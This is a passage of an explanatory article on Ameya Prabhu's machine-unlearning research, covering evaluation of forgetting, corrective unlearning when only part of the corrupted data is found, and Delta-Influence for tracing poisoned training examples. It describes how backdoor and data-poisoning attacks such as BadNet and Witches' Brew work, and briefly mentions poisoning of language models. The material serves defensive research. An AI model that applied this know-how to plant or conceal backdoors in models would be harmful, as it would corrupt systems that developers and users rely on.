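# Ameya Prabhu on machine unlearning as an AI safety tool

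## Who is Ameya Prabhu, and what is machine unlearning meant to do?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the effect of particular training data, or a particular piece of knowledge or behaviour. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, and most of the early research to privacy law, which lets people demand the deletion of data that a company may already have used to train a model. Researchers have since proposed unlearning for AI safety too, both to repair models trained on corrupted data and to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Ameya Prabhu, a machine learning researcher who has worked at the University of Oxford and the Tübingen AI Center, has co-written papers on both uses and on how to test whether unlearning has worked.

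Prabhu came to machine unlearning from continual learning, the study of models that train on a stream of new data. The standard concern in that field is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from old examples as it trains on new ones. GDumb, a method by Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania, ignores the stream and trains only on a stored memory of examples. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) describes GDumb's central claim as being that this simple baseline entirely recovers the performance of methods designed to reduce forgetting. Prabhu's unlearning papers also tend to use simple baselines, and one of them deliberately uses catastrophic forgetting.

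Unlearning is a small part of Prabhu's work today. According to Prabhu's website in April 2026, Prabhu was a postdoctoral researcher at the Bethge Lab in Tübingen and was on the job market. The site listed five lines of research, none of them unlearning: continual learning in agents that monitor their own reasoning, post-training for self-improvement, long-horizon reasoning, the science of benchmarking, and forecasting with language models. The Bethge Lab's selected publications include PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark Prabhu co-wrote to test whether AI agents can carry out the later stages of a language model's training on their own.

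Joint papers are the only record of Prabhu's views on unlearning, and Prabhu's share in them varies. Shashwat Goel and Prabhu are equal first authors of the two experimental papers. The first, from 2022, studies how to measure forgetting. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to repair models when developers have found only some of the bad data. Fazl Barez conceived and led the position paper, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), and wrote most of it. According to its contribution statement, Tingchen Fu and Prabhu contributed substantially to sections 2 and 3, which cover applications, methods and evaluation, and edited the paper extensively. The open problems are in section 4, so it would be wrong to treat the paper's argument about them as Prabhu's own.

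### The retraining standard

A model is built from a training set of examples, such as labelled photographs. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often many millions of numbers, until its outputs fit those examples. After that, the model runs on the parameters alone. If a company deletes a photograph from its database, future training runs will not include it, but the parameters it helped to shape remain unchanged. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may have memorised personal details in training, and that developers or even other users might then reconstruct them.

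An unlearning method takes the trained model and a forget set, the training examples whose effect should be removed. The rest of the training data is the retain set. The surest way to remove the forget set's effect is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set, but for a large model this takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Exact unlearning aims for the same result with less computation. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) defines it as changing the model so that its outputs exactly match those of a model trained without the forget set. Approximate unlearning, also called inexact unlearning, only requires the outputs to be close.

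One family of exact methods splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion forces the developer to retrain only the affected parts. This works well for a handful of deletions, but larger numbers can affect nearly every part. In *Evaluating Inexact Unlearning Requires Revisiting Forgetting*, Goel, Prabhu and Kumaraguru (2022) calculated that if n deleted examples fall at random among P parts, the expected number of parts to retrain is P(1 − (1 − 1/P)^n). With 100 parts and 500 deletions, that is more than 99 parts. Splitting the data also tends to reduce accuracy, because each part yields a weaker model. Developers who need to delete many examples therefore have reason to use approximate methods, which need some test of success.

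The usual one is the retraining standard: an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on the retain set. Training involves chance, since the initial parameters and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so the comparison is between two distributions of possible models. The formal version borrows two small numbers, ε and δ, from the theory of differential privacy. Take any set R of possible models. The definition requires

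Pr[retraining gives a model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearning gives a model in R] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two procedures exchanged. With both numbers at zero, the two distributions are identical. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no group of models is more than about 11% likelier to come out of one procedure than out of the other. The δ allows a small additional margin of probability in which the ratio may fail.

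This standard gives a strong guarantee about removing data, but it guarantees less about the model's behaviour than it may seem to. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a training set of many circles and a few stars, where the forget set holds two of the circles and one star. A model retrained without them labels the two missing circles correctly because it still has plenty of circles to learn from, but it gets the missing star wrong because too few other stars remain. An unlearned model that meets the standard must do the same, so it will correctly label two of the three examples it has supposedly forgotten.

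The two cases differ in how much the model depended on having seen the example itself. In 2020, Vitaly Feldman proposed a score that measures this dependence. It is the probability that a model predicts an example's label when the example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. The score is close to zero for a typical circle, but it may be close to one for a photograph of a cat labelled "chair", since no model would predict that label without having trained on it. If every example in a forget set scores near zero, and removing them together changes little else, a developer can satisfy the retraining standard by leaving the model unchanged.

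### Removing data and removing a capability

Someone who wants their records removed from a model can reasonably accept a model that matches one retrained without them, because nothing in it then depends on those records having been in the training set. That match isn't enough for a developer who wants a model to be unable to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the forget set contains a hundred documents on the subject and the retain set contains another thousand, a model that perfectly matches retraining will still contain the knowledge.

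"Machine unlearning" refers to two different tasks. Data removal takes out the influence of identifiable training examples. Capability removal makes a model unable to do a kind of task, regardless of which data it learned the task from. Triantafillou and colleagues make a closely related distinction between "untraining" a forget set and "unlearning" the behaviour that the forget set represents. They change the reference point for unlearning, so that the model should match one retrained without any examples of the behaviour, including those missing from the forget set. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every such example.

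Even this definition covers only part of capability removal, because it needs a well-defined set of examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general capabilities, such as detecting edges in an image, that a model could learn from almost any data. Dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm, raises a similar difficulty, and Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning is much better suited to removing data than to controlling capabilities.

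Which tests are informative also depends on the task. A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in its training data. If the attack fails on the forget set, that is some evidence that the data was removed, but no evidence that the model has lost a dangerous skill.

### Why Goel and Prabhu wanted another test

In 2022 Goel and colleagues rejected the retraining standard as unnecessary, even for data removal. A model retrained on the retain set with a different learning rate, or for longer, has never seen the forget set, yet it may differ enough from the reference model to fail the comparison. They also thought the standard impossible to measure for deep networks, because comparing two distributions would require training too many models. Researchers instead compare one unlearned model with one retrained model, which shows little about the distributions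 behind them. Other work had found that training without the forget set can, in principle, produce the same model as training with it, so a developer who did nothing might pass a comparison of single models.

They proposed instead to define forgetting as removing the information that the forget set contributed and the retain set could not supply. They would then judge a method on forgetting, accuracy and efficiency.

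*Mirror Mirror on the Wall* takes nearly the opposite view. It blames reliance on scores for several known failures of unlearning, including attacks that exploit the unlearning process, and calls for a return to indistinguishability. Both positions have some merit. The retraining standard gives developers a precise statement to prove, which no score does, but for a deep network they usually have no proof and can only compute a score. Goel and colleagues also left their own definition incomplete, listing how to formalise "information" as an open question. By 2024, Goel and Prabhu were describing retraining as the gold standard for privacy and objecting to it only when some of the bad data is still in the retain set.

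### The Interclass Confusion test

The 2022 paper's lasting contribution is a test called Interclass Confusion, in which researchers plant an error in the training data and then check whether unlearning removes it. Precog, a research group at IIIT Hyderabad, lists the paper on its *Machine Unlearning* page under its later title, *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, with Amartya Sanyal, Ser-Nam Lim and Philip Torr as additional authors.

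In the main experiment, Goel and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They took 2,000 cats and 2,000 dogs, about half of each class in the training data, and swapped their labels. They trained a 110-layer network on the result, then gave the unlearning method all 4,000 mislabelled images as the forget set. Afterwards, they counted how often the network still confused cats with dogs or dogs with cats. They did this on the forget set to measure how much of the specific mislabelling remained, and on new images to check whether the confusion extended beyond the training data.

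The swap matters because it creates information that exists only in the forget set. When researchers delete correctly labelled images at random, a network can learn much the same things from the remaining data, so the deletion has little detectable effect. Error on new images was 8.4% for the original network and 9.3% after full retraining. Deleting a whole class is also too easy a test. Retraining only the network's last layer was enough to stop it from ever predicting the deleted class, as full retraining does, but this shortcut failed badly on the swapped labels.

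Goel and colleagues showed this with two simple baselines. EU-k, for "exact unlearning", freezes the early layers and retrains the last k from scratch on the retain set. CF-k, for "catastrophic forgetting", also freezes the early layers, but it continues training the last k from their current weights, for half as long, and relies on the network to forget data it is no longer trained on. The table gives the average number of confused images over three runs.

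| Model | Confused images in the forget set (of 4,000) | Confused new images (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,054 | 901 |
| CF-1 | 2,295 | 621 |
| EU-1 | 2,299 | 624 |
| CF-10 | 1,241 | 350 |
| EU-10 | 1,156 | 354 |
| CF-50 | 571 | 229 |
| EU-50 | 458 | 210 |
| Retrained from scratch | 377 | 180 |

On the forget set, EU-1 closes only 28% of the gap between the original network and the retrained one. The frozen layers still mix up the features of cats and dogs, and a new final layer can do little to correct this. This counts against several earlier methods that altered only the final layer. EU-50 closes 97% of the gap and CF-50 closes 93%, with almost no change in accuracy on the other eight classes. Results were similar on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. The number of confused images in a forget set of 400 fell from 397 to 81 with CF-50 and to 52 with EU-50, compared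 with 59 after full retraining.

The baselines also did well against more elaborate methods. Fisher forgetting estimates how sensitive a network's outputs are to each parameter, which takes so much memory that the comparison used a small subset of CIFAR-10. It left slightly more confusion than there had been before unlearning, and took 143 seconds, against 9 for retraining from scratch. A related method, NTK-Fisher, took as long. It removed most of the wrong labels in the forget set but left 31 new images confused, against 19 for EU-1. The two Fisher methods depend on special assumptions, so the networks were not all trained the same way, and the exact margins should be read with some caution. EU-1 also saved little time on such a small problem, taking 9.6 seconds against 12.8 for its own full retraining. CF-1 took 4.6 seconds and forgot a little less.

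How a developer trains the original model also affects the results. With CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another, the original network retained 2,178 wrong labels instead of 3,054, and EU-10 then reduced the count to 663 instead of 1,156. A developer comparing two unlearning methods therefore needs to start both from similarly trained models, or the comparison may mostly reflect the original training.

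None of these figures is a guarantee. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that label confusion is one specific kind of influence, and that designers could tune a method to remove it and little else. There is no pass mark, because even the retrained network confuses some cats and dogs, and a total over 4,000 images cannot show whether any single image still influences the model. The developer also has to plant the error before training, so the test can rank methods in a laboratory but cannot confirm a deletion from a model already in use. The test also gives the method every mislabelled image, which real developers can seldom do. When Goel and colleagues reused the test in 2024 without that assumption, even full retraining no longer reliably removed the confusion.

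## Can unlearning repair a model when only some of the bad data is known?

Developers who train a model on data from across the web cannot check all of it. If they later discover that some of the data is wrong or has been tampered with, they have probably found only some of the bad data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues tested whether developers can repair the model using only the bad data they have found. Most of the methods, including retraining from scratch, needed nearly all of the bad data. One method removed a simple backdoor when given a tenth of it, but made the model less accurate on ordinary images.

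### The corrective unlearning problem

Call the training set S_tr and the corrupted examples in it S_m. An adversary may have altered the inputs, the labels or both. The developer finds some of the corrupted examples, S_f, and gives them to an unlearning method as the forget set, along with the trained model and the rest of the data. The identified fraction is

α = |S_f| / |S_m|.

If there are 500 corrupted images and the developer finds 50, α is 0.1. In practice the developer knows neither α nor the kind of manipulation, so a good method should work for many kinds.

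The corruption harms the model on some range of inputs, D_m. For a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it sees a chosen trigger, D_m is every image containing the trigger. For Interclass Confusion, the label-swapping test from 2022, it is every image of the two swapped classes. If M_u is the model after unlearning and y is the correct label of a new image x, the two scores are

Acc_corr = Pr[M_u(x) = y, given that x is in D_m]

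Acc_retain = Pr[M_u(x) = y, given that x is not in D_m].

Corrected accuracy (Acc_corr) measures the repair, and retain accuracy (Acc_retain) measures side effects. Both are compared with the scores of a reference model trained from scratch without any of S_m. A developer who has found only part of S_m cannot train that model, but researchers who planted the corruption themselves can. They can then find how large α must be before a method reaches, say, 90% of the reference model's corrected accuracy.

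Privacy isn't required here, so it doesn't matter whether an outsider can tell that S_f was in the training data. Removing S_f should make the model more accurate, whereas deleting good but private data usually makes it less accurate.

### Why retraining stops being the ideal

Retraining on the retain set works when the forget set contains everything the developer wants to remove. When α is below 1, the retain set still contains the rest of S_m, and the new model learns from it.

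Suppose an attacker poisons 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and the developer finds 400 of them. The retain set then has 49,600 images, of which 100 carry the trigger. Those 100 images, about 0.2% of the set, are enough to teach the new model the backdoor. Goel and colleagues found that retraining brought no improvement when developers had found less than 80% of the poisoned images, and that even 80% was not enough. They saw similar trends when they poisoned only 100 images.

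When α is below 1, unlearning becomes a statistical problem. In privacy work, developers know the right answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Here, even unlimited computing power would not give the developer a clean training set, so the developer has to infer something about the unidentified examples from the identified ones. How hard this is depends on how many corrupted examples the developer has, how many dimensions the data has, and how complex a rule is needed to tell corrupted examples from clean ones. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions, and in the main backdoor experiments the developer has at most 500 poisoned examples. Goel and colleagues cite lower bounds from learning theory which suggest that the inference may be impossible when the identified set is small and the manipulation is hard to detect.

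### Five methods and two kinds of corruption

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the backdoor, the researchers used a simple attack called BadNet. In 1% of the training images, they turned about three pixels (0.3% of the image) white in the bottom-right corner and changed the label to class zero. For Interclass Confusion, they swapped labels between cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and between maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100. Swapping labels is a weaker attack, so on CIFAR-10 they had to corrupt 10% of the data to see a clear effect. They varied α from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran each setting three times.

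They compared five methods:

- Retraining from scratch on everything except S_f.
- Catastrophic forgetting, which continues to train the whole network on everything except S_f.
- Bad Teacher, which trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on S_f and the original model elsewhere.
- Scrub, which alternates between pushing the model away from its original outputs on S_f and preserving its behaviour on the rest. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) reports that Scrub was by far the best method at removing class confusion when it had all the mislabelled data.
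- Selective Synaptic Dampening, or SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter unusually much to S_f.

Only SSD worked against the backdoor at low α. It restored accuracy on triggered images when given 10% of the poisoned examples, or 50 images. Scrub did better than catastrophic forgetting on the backdoor and worse on Interclass Confusion, but neither worked well when much of the corruption was unidentified. Bad Teacher did poorly on both, as one might expect, since it aims for random outputs and the developer wants correct ones. On Interclass Confusion, retraining improved steadily as α rose, but SSD brought no improvement at any α.

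The table gives the average change in retain accuracy, in percentage points, and the average running time.

| Method | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, CIFAR-100 | Confusion, CIFAR-10 | Confusion, CIFAR-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.75 | +0.23 | +0.44 | −0.01 | 49.9 |
| Catastrophic forgetting | +0.97 | +0.40 | +0.79 | +0.31 | 10.5 |
| Bad Teacher | +0.29 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.04 | 33.2 |
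| Scrub | +0.69 | +0.09 | −3.27 | −0.06 | 16.9 |
| SSD | −8.94 | −3.25 | −1.63 | −5.43 | 1.8 |

SSD was the fastest method and the only one that could remove a backdoor when given only a few examples. But on CIFAR-10 it cut accuracy on ordinary images from 90.5% to about 81.6%. It was also very sensitive to its settings. The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings at each value of α and kept the best, judging by validation accuracy and by how many images in S_f changed class.

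### How Selective Synaptic Dampening works

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, designed SSD for data removal. They assumed that some weights are specialised for particular training examples, while others are important for the whole dataset. SSD tries to find the specialised weights and shrink them, in four steps.

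1. For each weight θ_i, calculate its importance to the training set, F_tr(i). This is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to each example's label. It is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably alter how well the model fits the data.
2. Calculate the same quantity on the forget set alone, F_f(i).
3. Select the weight if F_f(i) > t × F_tr(i), where t is a threshold that the developer chooses.
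4. Multiply each selected weight by β_i = min(λ × F_tr(i) / F_f(i), 1), where λ controls the strength of the dampening. Leave the others alone.

With t = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 50 times as important to the forget set as to the training set shrinks to 1/50 of its value, while one that is only four times as important does not change.

SSD does no further training, so the network cannot relearn the backdoor from the poisoned images that the developer missed. Those images still count towards F_tr, but they do little to protect the weights behind the backdoor. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) explain in *Potion* that this is because F_tr is an average over the whole training set, in which the missed images are a tiny minority.

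### Why it removes a backdoor but not a confusion

Goel and colleagues suspected that a network stores a backdoor in a few weights that link the trigger to the wrong label, but spreads confusion between two classes over many weights. They compared the ratio F_f / F_tr for every weight. In the poisoned network a few outliers had ratios of around 800, while in the confused network none reached 200. This fits earlier work in which researchers removed backdoors by pruning a few weights. Shrinking the outlying weights also removes the backdoor, so the difference in ratios is less likely to be a coincidence.

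SSD's success with few examples may not extend far beyond backdoors. *UnAct* (2026) used SSD to remove a whole class from an image classifier, then measured how far the result was from a retrained model. On three datasets, SSD came within a factor of two of its own best result only when it received every image of the class (5,000, 2,500 or 500 images, depending on the dataset). Choosing a new threshold for each smaller forget set did not fix this.

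In the medical dataset PCam, the model has to decide whether scans of lymph node tissue show metastatic cancer. SSD again removed the backdoor at low α, while retraining, catastrophic forgetting and Bad Teacher again needed most of the poisoned data. This time Scrub also did well. Scrub pushes the model away from the wrong label, and when there are only two labels, that pushes it towards the right one, so the task itself supplies missing information. With ten classes there are nine other labels, so the same push may not lead to the correct one.

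### What the results assume

These results depend on S_f being a random sample of S_m. A developer could get such a sample by carefully inspecting a random portion of the training data. An automatic detector that catches only the most obvious tampering would produce a less representative set, and the experiments do not cover that case. The experiments also assume no false positives, so S_f never includes a clean example.

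Goel and colleagues say that an ideal method should withstand attacks designed with knowledge of the unlearning procedure, but they did not test any such attacks. For example, an attacker who expected the developer to use SSD might design a backdoor that avoids creating outlying weights. Goel and colleagues tested only image classifiers trained on labelled data and left language models to future work.

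To use even the two scores, a researcher must know which inputs the corruption affects, which is harder if an attacker hides the target or tries to lower accuracy everywhere. Testing only on new images may also miss a small corruption. When the researchers corrupted fewer labels in the confusion test, the network made few extra errors on new images but still misclassified the corrupted training images, so they recommend checking both.

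Goel and colleagues offer no guarantee for any method. They ask what conditions a "representative" set must meet, how large it must be, and whether anyone could design an algorithm with a guarantee on Acc_corr and Acc_retain. Such a guarantee would differ from the retraining standard because it would concern how well the model performs, not which data shaped it.

### How far later methods have come

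Backdoor removal improved quickly. In *Potion*, Schoepf and colleagues kept SSD's basic procedure but used an importance measure that produces fewer extreme values, so the method is less likely to damage the wrong weights. They also automated the choice of threshold with a search that gradually strengthens the dampening and stops when the model's agreement with the attacker's labels on S_f falls below a fifth of its original level.

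They repeated the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0.2%, 1% and 2% of the data poisoned. Relative to a model trained without poison, their method restored 93.7% of performance on triggered images, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. It lost an average of 1.4 points of accuracy elsewhere, compared with 5.7 for SSD. When given only one poisoned image, their method still restored 68%, though results varied considerably between settings, while SSD had no effect.

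*Potion* was designed only for backdoors and does badly on other corruptions. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) attribute this to differences in regularity, which is how much the corrupted examples have in common. Backdoors are highly regular because every poisoned image has the same trigger and the same wrong label. Random mislabelling has almost no regularity, and Interclass Confusion lies in between. Regularity also helps explain why retraining fails so abruptly on backdoors. A few leftover examples are enough to teach the model the shared pattern, which it then applies to every image with the trigger, whereas a leftover random label mostly harms the model's answer for that one image.

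REM is meant to work at any level of regularity. It accepts that training on the retain set will bring some of the corruption back, and tries to control where in the network it goes:

1. Add new, randomly initialised neurons to the network.
2. Remove the corruption from the original neurons with a method that uses only S_f. This lowers accuracy.
3. Repair the accuracy by training on all the data, including the corrupted examples. Each example passes through the original neurons and its own random selection of new ones, except that all of S_f shares a single selection. The shared neurons learn the corruption, while a penalty discourages the original neurons from relearning it.
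4. Delete the new neurons.

The researchers tested REM on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images, three levels of regularity and α from 0.1 to 1. The score was accuracy on the corrupted images, judged by their correct labels, multiplied by accuracy on a clean test set. REM averaged 73.4%, against 48.5% for retraining, 36.2% for *Potion* and 31.7% for the unrepaired model. These tests used a network at half its normal capacity, which memorises fewer wrong labels. At full capacity REM fell to 59.7%, still ahead of retraining at 40.4%, and the repaired model misclassified about a third of the corrupted images. REM also led on a vision transformer and on a second image dataset. It used the same settings for every kind of corruption on a given network, which is useful because a developer may not know which kind is present.

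Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2024), with Goel as one of the advisers, applied corrective unlearning to graph neural networks in *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*. These networks classify items partly by the items they are linked to. Bad data can spread through the links from one item to its neighbours, but the links also let the developer trace it. The method, Cognac, alters the features of the known bad items and finds the neighbours whose outputs change most. It then moves the network's representations of those neighbours away from the bad items and towards their other neighbours. It alternates this step with training the network against the bad labels and on the remaining data.

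Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy when only 5% of the corrupted items had been identified, and it often beat retraining. In one comparison on a network of computer science co-authors, it raised accuracy on the affected classes from 44.3% to 79.3%, compared with 90.1% for a model trained on fully corrected data. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 82.3%. Cognac relies on linked items usually being similar, and Kolipaka and colleagues say it does not guarantee success against arbitrary attacks.

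Other researchers have used different information in place of a forget set. Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *SAP*, find a small set of probably clean examples and use them to suppress the effect of wrong labels. This improved accuracy by up to 6% on CIFAR data with a quarter of the labels corrupted. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, need none of the original training data. They create new examples of the suspected corruption, briefly train the model on them to make the problem worse, and then move the weights in the opposite direction. They report that this nearly eliminates backdoors with little damage. But the developer must already know what the corruption looks like, including the trigger, which Goel and colleagues assumed would be unknown.

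Santana and Cordeiro (2026) show in *Forget or Fine-tune?* that partial identification is less of a problem for ordinary labelling errors. They gave three unlearning methods between 25% and 100% of the randomly mislabelled images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose steadily with the share identified, and even partial unlearning helped substantially. One would expect this from the regularity argument, since the remaining errors share no pattern for the model to generalise. Santana and Cordeiro did not test the effect of wrongly flagging clean images.

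They also found a case in which retraining was a poor target even with α equal to 1. They replaced 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images with pictures of unrelated objects and gave those pictures random labels. The model trained on this mixture reached 95.1% accuracy, but retraining without the unrelated pictures lowered accuracy to 91.0%. The pictures helped the network learn useful visual features despite their random labels. A developer who cares about accuracy should therefore check that the bad data is harmful before removing it.

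Retraining and the methods that imitate it degrade rapidly on backdoors when developers have identified less than 80% of the bad data. In April 2026, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* still described existing methods in general this way, which is too pessimistic about *Potion* and REM. Both have made real progress on planted corruptions in small image models, but nobody has shown that they would withstand an attacker who knows how they work.

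### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues treat these failures as evidence for their distinction between untraining and unlearning. Here, untraining means matching a model trained without S_f, and unlearning means matching one trained without any of S_m. When α is below 1, a method can therefore succeed at untraining and fail at unlearning. The developer who finds 400 of 500 poisoned images and retrains without them has untrained those 400 perfectly, but the model still has a backdoor.

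They classify corrective unlearning as unlearning, and cite Goel and colleagues' results to show that methods designed for untraining fail at it. By the same definitions, the 2022 version of Interclass Confusion tested untraining, because it gave each method every mislabelled image.

The distinction also shows why a guarantee is hard to give. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a partial forget set does not uniquely specify the behaviour to remove. Fifty images with a white patch and the label "aeroplane" might come from an attack that uses only white patches, or from one that also uses patches of other colours. Those fifty images alone are not enough to distinguish the two attacks, so any guarantee about the rest of S_m requires an assumption about how the corrupted examples resemble one another. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open how large the forget set must be, and when a developer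 would do better to look for more of the bad data.

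## Can one wrong output lead back to the data that caused it?

The experiments on corrective unlearning began with a set of corrupted examples that the developer had already found. In practice, the first sign of trouble may be a single wrong output. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace such an output back to the training data that caused it. Prabhu is the fifth of its six authors, and Amartya Sanyal, who also worked on *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, is the last. The 2024 preprint was subtitled "Unlearning Poisons via Influence Functions", and the journal version replaced "Unlearning" with "Identifying". The new title is more accurate, because the method finds the poisoned examples but relies on existing techniques to remove them.

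### What an influence function estimates

A developer could measure how much a training example matters to an output by deleting the example and retraining. For 50,000 examples, that would take 50,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the same thing from one trained model. It uses the loss, L, a number that is large when the model fits an example badly. For a training example z and a test input x with label y, the influence is

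I(z; x, y) = ∇L(x, y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It gives the direction in which changing the parameters would make the model fit z worse, so training on z pushes the parameters the opposite way.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss over the training set curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the estimate in steep directions, where the other examples hold the parameters in place, and increases it in flat ones.
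- ∇L(x, y) is the gradient of the loss on the test input, which converts the change in parameters into a change in the output of interest.

Dividing the result by the number of training examples estimates how much the test loss would rise if the developer deleted z. Suppose a model has one parameter, with a gradient of 2 on z, a gradient of 3 on the test input and a curvature of 6. The influence is 3 × 2 / 6 = 1, so with 50,000 training examples, deleting z would raise the test loss by about 0.00002. Influence is positive when training on z makes the label y more likely for this input, and negative when it makes y less likely. *Delta-Influence* prints the formula with a minus sign in front, but its rule of looking for falls in influence makes sense only without the minus sign.

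The estimate relies on an approximation that holds best for small changes to simple models. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that influence functions work well for classical methods but do not capture how deep networks depend on their data. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing a set of examples when a model has at least about as many parameters as examples, even in logistic regression. The Hessian is also too large to compute directly, with 10¹⁴ entries for a network of ten million parameters, so practical methods such as EK-FAC approximate it. Li and colleagues found that EK-FAC and another leading method, TRAK, often failed to attribute a poisoned model's behaviour to the right training examples.

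### How Delta-Influence uses it

Delta-Influence looks at how each training example's influence changes when the test input changes. The developer begins with one input that the attack affects, such as a photograph of a dog with a small white patch that the model labels "aeroplane". The method then has five steps:

1. Calculate the influence of every training example on the label "aeroplane" for this photograph.
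2. Make several altered versions of the test input by changing its label and distorting the image.
3. Recalculate every training example's influence for each altered version, and subtract its original influence.
4. Flag the training examples whose influence falls sharply under nearly all of the alterations.
5. Remove the flagged examples with an unlearning method, such as retraining without them.

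A poisoned training image strongly supports one association, between the patch and the label "aeroplane". If the label changes or the distortion spoils the patch, that support disappears, which Li and colleagues call influence collapse. A clean picture of an aeroplane may also lose influence under some alterations, but it should do so less consistently, so the method requires influence to fall under nearly all of them. Comparing each example with itself should also discount unusual examples that have a high influence on almost every output.

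The developer needs the training data and must have noticed at least one output that the attack caused, but doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like or how the attack works. If nobody has yet triggered a backdoor, there is no wrong output to trace.

### How well it works

Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three attacks. BadNet is the white-patch backdoor. The Frequency Trigger alters an image's frequency components, which leaves a faint pattern across the whole picture. Witches' Brew uses no trigger. They counted a defence as successful if the attack worked less than 5% of the time after unlearning. Delta-Influence succeeded in all six combinations of attack and dataset, while the best rival detectors succeeded in three.

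This success can require discarding a lot of clean data. Recall is the share of poisoned images that a method flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned. In one case, Delta-Influence had a recall of 100% and a precision of 13.3%. At that precision, a developer would flag about 3,760 images to find 500 poisoned ones. The other 3,260 or so would be clean, which is 6.6% of the clean images in a training set of 50,000. A developer with plenty of data could probably accept this loss. It would matter more if the false positives came mainly from a few classes, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class.

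The researchers also used Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, and gave the method one, five or ten affected test images. They report that Delta-Influence achieved the best unlearning in every setting on all three datasets. All these tests used image classifiers. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (2025) applies influence functions to a similar problem in language models, where an attacker can choose a trigger that looks like ordinary text.

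### Why a fifth of the poisons can be enough

In Witches' Brew, the attacker chooses a target image and a wrong label for it, then slightly changes some of the training images but not their labels. The attacker calculates these changes so that training on the images pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. Someone inspecting the data would see normal pictures with correct labels.

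In one test of this attack, Delta-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but removing the images it flagged stopped the attack. When the researchers instead removed the other 80.6%, the attack still worked 100% of the time. Apparently, most of the poisoned images contributed little to the attack, and Delta-Influence found the ones that made it work.

The second result is strong evidence that most of the poisons were unnecessary, but the comparison is imperfect. Removing the flagged set also removed the clean images that the method had flagged by mistake, and some of those may have helped the attack, for example by resembling the target.

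The fraction of poisoned images identified (α) is therefore less informative here than it was for BadNet, where the poisoned images are interchangeable and a small leftover group can preserve the backdoor. The images in a Witches' Brew attack seem to differ much more in importance, so a developer who finds the most important fifth may be better off than one who finds a random four-fifths.

### Removing the poisons once they are found

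With the examples that Delta-Influence flagged, retraining and plain fine-tuning gave the best results. Selective Synaptic Dampening lost accuracy, though it had been the only method to remove a backdoor when given a random tenth of the poisoned examples.

The contents of the flagged set explain the reversal. Delta-Influence usually has high recall, so few poisons remain from which a retrained model could relearn the attack. It also flags many clean images, but retraining without them only makes the training set somewhat smaller. At a precision of 13.3%, about 87% of the flagged set is clean, so Selective Synaptic Dampening is likely to shrink weights that the model needs for ordinary images, and it does no further training to repair the damage.

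Fine-tuning has less support elsewhere. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example, with no clean ones mixed in. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation spent on the original training. They tested GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive, and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. With 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned by the Witches' Brew attack, none of the eight methods matched retraining, and fine-tuning typically failed to stop the attack even though it preserved accuracy. The title is somewhat misleading, since the methods that failed were substitutes for retraining that use less computation, and retraining without all the poisoned examples was the benchmark for success.

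Fine-tuning did much better against an attack designed to lower accuracy on everything. With 1,250 poisoned images, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%. Fine-tuning raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. CF-k and EU-k, the two baselines from Goel and Prabhu's 2022 paper, lowered it to 63.8% and 43.3%, possibly because their frozen early layers kept much of the damage. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that also gave each method all the poisoned data, likewise found that success varied widely with the type and setting of the attack.

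Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for these failures, which they tested on simple linear models:

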